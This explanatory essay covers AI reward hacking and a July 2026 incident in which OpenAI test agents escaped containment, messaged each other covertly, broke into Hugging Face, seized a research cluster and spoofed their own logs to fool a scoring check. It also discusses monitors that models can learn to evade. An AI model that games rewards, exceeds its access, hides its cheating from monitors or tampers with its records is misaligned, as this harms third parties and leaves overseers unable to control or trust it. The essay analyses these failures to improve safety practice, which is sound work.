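The Qwen team also took up an idea from OpenAI for its monitor, citing a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues on watching what models do during training. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues warned that if developers penalise the model for what the monitor finds, the model can learn to keep cheating while hiding it from the text. The Qwen team's monitor checks actions instead, which are harder to disguise, though a model could still cheat in a way the monitor doesn't recognise.

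It is less clear how widely Anthropic's remedy has spread. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite two other papers from 2025 on changing the instructions a model sees during training, so other researchers have at least studied the approach, but that isn't evidence that another company uses it to train its products. OpenAI's goblin investigation produced new auditing tools. The company mentions only its own researchers using them, though the comparison behind them is simple enough for any laboratory to repeat.

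Masud and colleagues propose a standard for reporting rewards in software tasks. If laboratories used it, readers could compare remedies more easily, but laboratories would still have to report their failures.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

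The problem had begun two months earlier, while the research model was still in training. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Event | When it happened | When people noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | From 12 May | One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May | Early August, in a conference talk |
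| Agents overload a shared internal system | 4 July | OpenAI's security team opened an incident on 5 July | August |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster | 13–19 July | OpenAI on 19 July | Full account on 26 August |

On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

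The first row is the most important for other laboratories. Someone at OpenAI had seen the warning signs about six weeks before the attack, but the people who led the response on 5 July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the overloaded system, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. The company had part of the record of a near miss, but the lesson didn't get from one of its teams to another, let alone to a competitor.

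Anthropic disclosed a separate problem on 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. The public therefore learned of some of these tests more than two months after they took place.

### Rewards and containment

OpenAI's account offers lessons about why the agents behaved as they did and why nothing stopped them. These two problems need different fixes.

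The agents' training had rewarded similar behaviour, including attempts to look for hidden files, inspect scoring code and probe the limits of the system. When OpenAI later searched the training records, it found that these attempts had become more frequent. OpenAI says only that these rewards "may have contributed" to the attack, which is a fair reading of the evidence, since nobody has retrained the model without them.

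The tasks were also a problem. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of the tasks may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Agents spend longer on hard tasks, so this doesn't prove that impossible tasks cause cheating. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did reduce cheating in some situations by giving models a way to decline, and another laboratory could test that change with little effort.

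Agents had read the public version of the scoring program, which checks how an agent found its answer as well as whether the answer is right. Most already had the right answers by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the check on method. OpenAI's own version didn't include that check, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

This shows a limit of the reward function testing described in earlier sections. Even if a designer had confirmed that OpenAI's scoring program gave no reward for the attack, the agents would still have attacked, because they had guessed wrong about how the program worked. The delivery robot can't make this mistake because it can't read about its own reward.

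The containment lessons are more familiar to security engineers. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI will restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects, alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem, and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a second internal model, in a separate test, used access that earlier agents had left behind. Containing a run therefore includes cleaning up after earlier ones.

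OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise systems can drop more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's settings and instructions. That is encouraging for ordinary users, but laboratories test models with fewer safeguards to find out what they can do.

Like the delivery robot's safety filter, containment leaves the incentives unchanged, so agents that are blocked on one route may look for another. Better rewards might make the attempts rarer but can't guarantee that every attempt fails, so a laboratory needs both. The two kinds of lesson are also shared differently. OpenAI reported one software flaw to the affected product's maker, which can then repair it for every customer. There is no supplier to notify about a reward that encourages cheating, so every other laboratory has to read the account, recognise the same fault in its own training and fix it separately.

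### What outsiders could examine

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that it was working with METR, the security company CrowdStrike and the AI safety group Redwood Research. CrowdStrike helped check the account of what the agents did inside the affected networks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied why the agents did it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three investigators worked for METR and the third was Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI and, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, took no payment.

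They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. They also corrected a common press report that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions, and 7 percent of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so any laboratory that investigates an agent needs a log that the agent can't change.

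The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first messages in May, most of the training that rewarded cheating, and the final week, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own network. Forlini notes that OpenAI also did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Other laboratories can't tell from the report whether those instructions encouraged the agents to keep going regardless of the consequences, even though the wording of instructions is one of the easiest things to change.

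Some readers thought the terms were too restrictive. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators but wanted OpenAI to allow full editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues do state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

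METR itself has called for deeper, independent investigations into root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would need: complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining a large model would be expensive, and a company would have good reason to limit who sees its training data, but retraining would test whether the rewards caused the attack. The investigators couldn't establish this by reading transcripts for six days.
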